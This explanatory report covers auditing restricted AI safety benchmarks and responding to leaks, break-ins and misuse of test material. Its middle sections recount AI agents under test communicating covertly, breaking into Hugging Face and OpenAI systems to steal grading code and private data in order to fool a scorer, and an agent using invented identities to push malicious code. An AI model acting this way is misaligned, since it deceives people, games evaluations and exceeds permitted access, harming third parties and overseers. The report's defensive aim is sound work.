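BenchRisk works better as a list of questions to ask a benchmark's maker than as a ranking. Some of its authors disclose that they also worked on AILuminate. When five of the authors separately rated one benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions (kappa 0.53). The ratings also rely on what makers say about their own practices, without requiring evidence. For a restricted test, outsiders often cannot check those statements.

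Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks, for example with a fixed list of harmful requests. This is understandable, since a fixed set of questions can hardly cover a danger that nobody has thought of. Only about a third of the benchmarks clearly documented what they left out, which is less excusable.

The review also found that 79% of benchmarks relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and that 68% tested only single exchanges, although real conversations are often longer. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. A failure rate doesn't measure how often the situation arises. Suppose two chatbots each mishandle 1% of messages about self-harm. If one receives such a message once in 1,000 conversations and the other once in 10,000, the first will give ten times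 as many harmful replies per conversation. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend combining benchmark results with data on real use.

### How outsiders can check a test they may not read

A published design lets outsiders find many weaknesses without seeing the items. *ABC-Bench* shows that the experts had to write programs, even though readers cannot see the instructions for *Screening Evasion*. The design also has to record changes to a familiar test. OpenAI's report on o3 used a public biology test that the company had changed from multiple choice to open answers, so the scores could not be compared with earlier ones. But a design cannot show that the items match their description. STREAM has the same limit, because it checks how well developers report a test and not the test's quality.

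Sample items give readers a better idea of a test's style and difficulty, and expose careless wording. But a critic cannot tell from the university group's 60 harmless samples whether the other 300 items measure a dangerous skill.

Someone outside the group therefore has to read the restricted items. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give any details they withhold from the public to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and publish that body's statement in their own report. The statement should say how many items the reviewers read, who selected them, how many were wrong and what the reviewers could not see. It should also disclose the reviewers' ties to the maker.

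Reviewers should first use the group's published hash to confirm that they have the file the group used, then choose items to check at random. Suppose they read 60 of the 300 and find no wrong answers. If the full key contained 13 errors, they would have only about a 5% chance of missing them all, so they can be fairly confident that it contains no more than 13. This assumes that they can recognise a wrong answer. The group can test this by adding ten deliberate mistakes to the reviewers' copy and publishing how many they catch.

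An audit can establish that the answers are sound and that the items fit the stated risk, but it takes a trial to establish that the score predicts what people will do in a laboratory. In a small field, the reviewers may also have trained with the people who wrote the items and share their mistaken beliefs.

The group can publish the results of some checks without revealing any items. For multiple-choice items, it can remove the questions and see whether models still pick the right options, which is how outsiders found the flaw in WMDP. To test the doctoral student's suspicion, it can give beginners a glossary and see how much their scores improve. A large improvement would suggest that she is right.

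Corrections should be public too. In a notice, the group might report that it re-examined 100 items, changed four answers and recalculated every score, and that no model's result moved by more than 1.3 points. The number of items re-examined is important because a group that reports no errors may not have looked for any. If a correction moves a model across a threshold that a government uses, the group should tell that government immediately, before publishing the notice.

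## Responding to leaks, break-ins and misuse

After an audit and a year of testing, reviewers have read the university group's benchmark items, developers' servers have processed them, and evaluators hold files of models' replies. Some of this material may leak however careful the group is, so the group should decide in advance how to respond.

### How test material escapes

Benchmarks leak most often through staff and contractors, who usually mean no harm. For example, a reviewer might paste a question into a chatbot to check the wording, a translator might leave a copy on an old laptop, or an employee might take the file to a new job.

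Leaks through published transcripts are easier to overlook. A researcher who would never post the questions may post a model's reasoning without noticing that it repeats them. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* nearly leaked questions this way.

Tests can also leak through outside companies' computers. Hosting platforms store files for many benchmark makers, and model-hosting firms run models for people who don't want to buy the hardware. A single break-in at either can expose several tests. In July 2026, the models under test themselves broke into one of these platforms.

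### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

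The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, lists finding solutions to particular tasks among the other reasons. Most agents already had the right flags, which they had worked out from public material without doing the tasks. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, and they wanted to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score" (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI, 2026).

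OpenAI's technical report describes how agents took a private archive of CyberGym, a related benchmark, and posted an encrypted copy in a public dataset. Other agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Whoever had stored this material on Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and could have done little to prevent the theft except keep the files elsewhere.

Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research computers. On July 19, five agents changed evaluation settings there and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November. A leak of grading code can be worse than a leak of a few questions, because new questions marked the same way would have the same weakness, so the benchmark's maker has to change the scoring as well.

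Unsolvable tasks seem to have contributed to the trouble. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. METR found that some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Makers should check that every task has a solution, and evaluators should let agents report a task as impossible. The university group's written questions carry much less of this risk, because a model can answer them without software tools or the internet.

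OpenAI had warnings before agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI connected its own agents with the break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. An evaluator should write down beforehand which events end a test, so that whoever is on call can stop it without first working out how serious the problem is.

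METR took no payment for its investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not examine the later break-in to OpenAI's own computers, so the public has only the company's account of the stolen grading code.

### How Britain's institute changed its tests

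Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs between July 25 and 28. One agent tried to add malicious code to a software project and used invented identities to try to persuade the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

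AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, to find out what an attacker could do with them. These agents therefore did not have to escape to reach the internet. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI acknowledged that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

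AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. The institute declared an incident, ended the tests and quarantined the affected systems. It then told GitHub, the software-sharing site the agents had used, and the two worked together to remove what an agent had left there and warn affected users, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*.

AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had made three changes, described in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026):

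- It controls agents' internet access more tightly.
- It monitors tests while they run.
- It has reassessed how it designs the tests and the computer systems they run on.

On October 1 the institute announced that it could resume most of its testing. It called this the first phase of the work, which it had done with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

Live monitoring addresses a weakness in detection, since the batch of tests had started three days before anyone noticed the transfers. Tighter internet controls may cause a test to underestimate the danger, because a real attacker's agent would have the whole internet to work with. But they also make it harder for an agent to send out questions that a maker has lent to an evaluator.

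### Fake secrets in two million prompts

Evaluators often pay a hosting firm to run open-weight models, and rely on its promise not to keep their questions. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos tested such promises over several months by planting fake secrets in two million prompts to AI services.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that each prompt contained a unique web address and a fake key to an empty cloud account. If somebody later tried the key, the researchers could identify the prompt that person had read and the firm that had received it.

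At least three firms had suffered break-ins, and none knew until the researchers told them. A longer Chinese version of the same report, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), adds that thieves took every request the researchers sent to one firm during several short periods, and tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two firms, some of the stolen requests carried an instruction not to retain them. That instruction forbids routine storage but cannot stop a thief already inside the system from copying a request as it arrives.

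Some prompts were exposed without a break-in. On certain resale markets, the provider offering the lowest price handles the request and can read and keep it. A Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted web addresses from more than half the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked as private. The Chinese developer MiniMax later confirmed that its security software had stored web addresses from some private requests and automatically opened some of them. It switched the software off for the routes involved and found no sign that outsiders had received the rest of the text in those requests.

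Dragos sells security services, so it benefits from alarming findings, but other companies acted on these. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosting firms, removed three of them. OpenRouter also withdrew the no-retention label from 125 services, which must pass a check to get it back. It notified customers who might be affected, but by December 1 it had not publicly named the three firms. Miller reports that they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Evaluators who used any of these three should treat the questions they sent as exposed.

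Running an open-weight model on the evaluator's own computers avoids these risks, but the least expensive complete machine that Dragos suggests costs $6,950, and the largest models need far more expensive hardware. An evaluator that has to use a hosting firm should deal with it directly, because each reseller in between can read the full text of every question.

The university group could also borrow the researchers' method and send a few decoy questions along with the real ones. Each decoy would ask about an invented laboratory product whose name appears nowhere else, with a different product for each firm. If one of the names later appeared on a website, the group would know which firm to investigate first. It should be careful about planting web addresses, because MiniMax's case shows that an automatic security scan can be mistaken for theft.

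### Leaked questions and leaked answers

Leaked questions make later scores unreliable, but the maker can write new questions. A leak of hazardous answers cannot be undone. Hugging Face made its stolen passwords useless by replacing them, but nobody can change the correct answer to a question about a pathogen.

A leaked file of a strong model's replies counts as a leak of answers. If the group cannot tell whether the answers leaked along with the questions, it should assume they did.

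| Step | Only questions leaked | Hazardous answers leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Compare the copy with the original and list the affected items | Do the same, using only people already approved to read the answers |
| Limit access | Pause sharing until the source is known | Also ask whoever hosts the copy to remove it |
| Notify users | Announce which items and scores are affected | Warn approved users privately first, and never say where the copy is |
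| Withdraw items | Retire them, then publish the questions if they are harmless | Retire them, and keep guarding the answers |
| Rescore | Recalculate every model's score without them | Do the same |
| Tell authorities | Only if a law or contract requires it | Immediately |

The group should keep guarding the answers because a leak to ten people is much less dangerous than a leak to everyone.

### The first week

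Suppose a stranger emails the university group to say that 40 of its 200 shared items are on a public website. A member of staff should save the page as evidence and compare it with the group's file by hand, without pasting anything into a search engine or chatbot. The wording may show which version leaked, and therefore who had it. OpenAI and Hugging Face made a similar comparison in July and realised they were investigating the same attack, because both had found the same stolen login details.

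The group should then suspend everyone's access, not just that of the most likely suspect, who may be innocent. On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all. A complete halt could delay testing of a model that is about to go on sale, so the group should store its held-out items separately, under different passwords. If the leak didn't reach those items, the group can keep testing with them.

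Users need to hear about a leak quickly, even if the group doesn't yet know the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation of an incident in which AI agents misbehave may take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The group's first notice could say when it discovered the leak, how many items leaked and whether they included answers. A later notice could explain how the leak happened.

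If answers have leaked, a public notice may send attackers looking for the file, so the group should try to have it removed before announcing the leak. It should not wait long, because developers need to keep the text out of their training data. The group can send developers a hash of the leaked file instead of the answers, although a hash will identify only exact copies.

The group should agree in advance on a government contact and on which items are dangerous enough to report. The contact for a pathogen question might be the national health security agency or AI safety institute, and a theft should also be reported to the police. Some reports are compulsory. For example, if the leaked items include personal messages sent to a helpline, European law generally requires the organisation to tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours. If an item is subject to export controls, the group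 may also need a lawyer, because a foreign reader may have seen it.

### Recalculating old scores

Withdrawing the 40 leaked items from the next test does not correct the scores the group has already published. Suppose a new model answered 156 of the 200 shared items correctly (78%) and an older one answered 140 (70%). The new model got 38 of the 40 leaked items right and the older one got 28. Without those items, the new model scores 118 out of 160, or about 74%, and the older model scores 112, still 70%. The new model's lead falls from 8 points to about 4.

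The group should recalculate both scores, even if the older model was finished before the leak, because a comparison is fair only if both models are scored on the same questions. It should publish the old and new figures side by side. A fall in the new model's score does not prove that it had been exposed to the leaked items, since they might have been easier for that model.

A private copy may have circulated for months before the public one appeared, so the group should mark as uncertain every score obtained after the last date on which it can be confident the items had not leaked.

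### When an approved user misuses the material

Misuse can happen without a public leak. Suppose the access log shows that a researcher approved to read 50 items has opened all 300, late at night, from an unfamiliar computer. She may have misunderstood the rules, or somebody may have stolen her password. The group should suspend the account before asking her about it, because it can restore access in an hour but cannot retrieve items that someone has copied.

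If a user made a mistake, the group can correct it and tell her institution. If she appears from the log to have been looking for the most dangerous answers, the group should go to the authorities before contacting her, because a warning would give her time to hide copies. Contract penalties are enough for a company that trained on the questions, but not for a person who may be planning to hurt someone.

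People will tell the group about careless mistakes only if they feel safe doing so. A specialist who pastes three benchmark items into a chatbot should be able to report it the same day without losing her place on the project. The group can then replace those three items, rather than learn a year later that scores have become unreliable and have to suspect every item.

### Replacing what is lost

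Even without a dramatic break-in, a benchmark wears out. Some items leak, others go out of date, and reviewers find mistakes in a few. Suppose a bank of 200 items loses 15% a year in these ways. If the maker writes no new ones, after three years it has

200 × 0.85³ ≈ 123

items left. To stay at 200, it has to add 30 a year, which is 15% of 200.

| Year | Usable items with no replacements | Usable items with 30 new ones a year | Answers to guard with replacements |
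|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 170 | 200 | 230 |
| 2 | 145 | 200 | 260 |
| 3 | 123 | 200 | 290 |

The last column grows because the maker still has to guard the answers to retired questions. By the third year, it is guarding 90 answers to questions that no longer measure anything. The maker should move these answers to a single offline copy and delete them once nobody needs them to check an old score.

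Replacing items also makes scores harder to compare over time. After three years, only about 123 of the original items remain in use, so a score of 75% may not mean what it did at the start. The maker can compare models from different years using only those items, but the comparison is less precise, and those items have had the most time to leak unnoticed.

A budget for 30 new items a year covers steady losses, but if a break-in exposed all 200 items, rebuilding the bank at that rate would take nearly seven years. With 100 unexposed items in reserve, the maker could resume testing immediately with half its former number. This would use up its held-out set, however, and it would need a new one before it could check for leaks again. Funders of a hazardous benchmark should therefore pay for a reserve and for some years of writing and reviewing items after launch.
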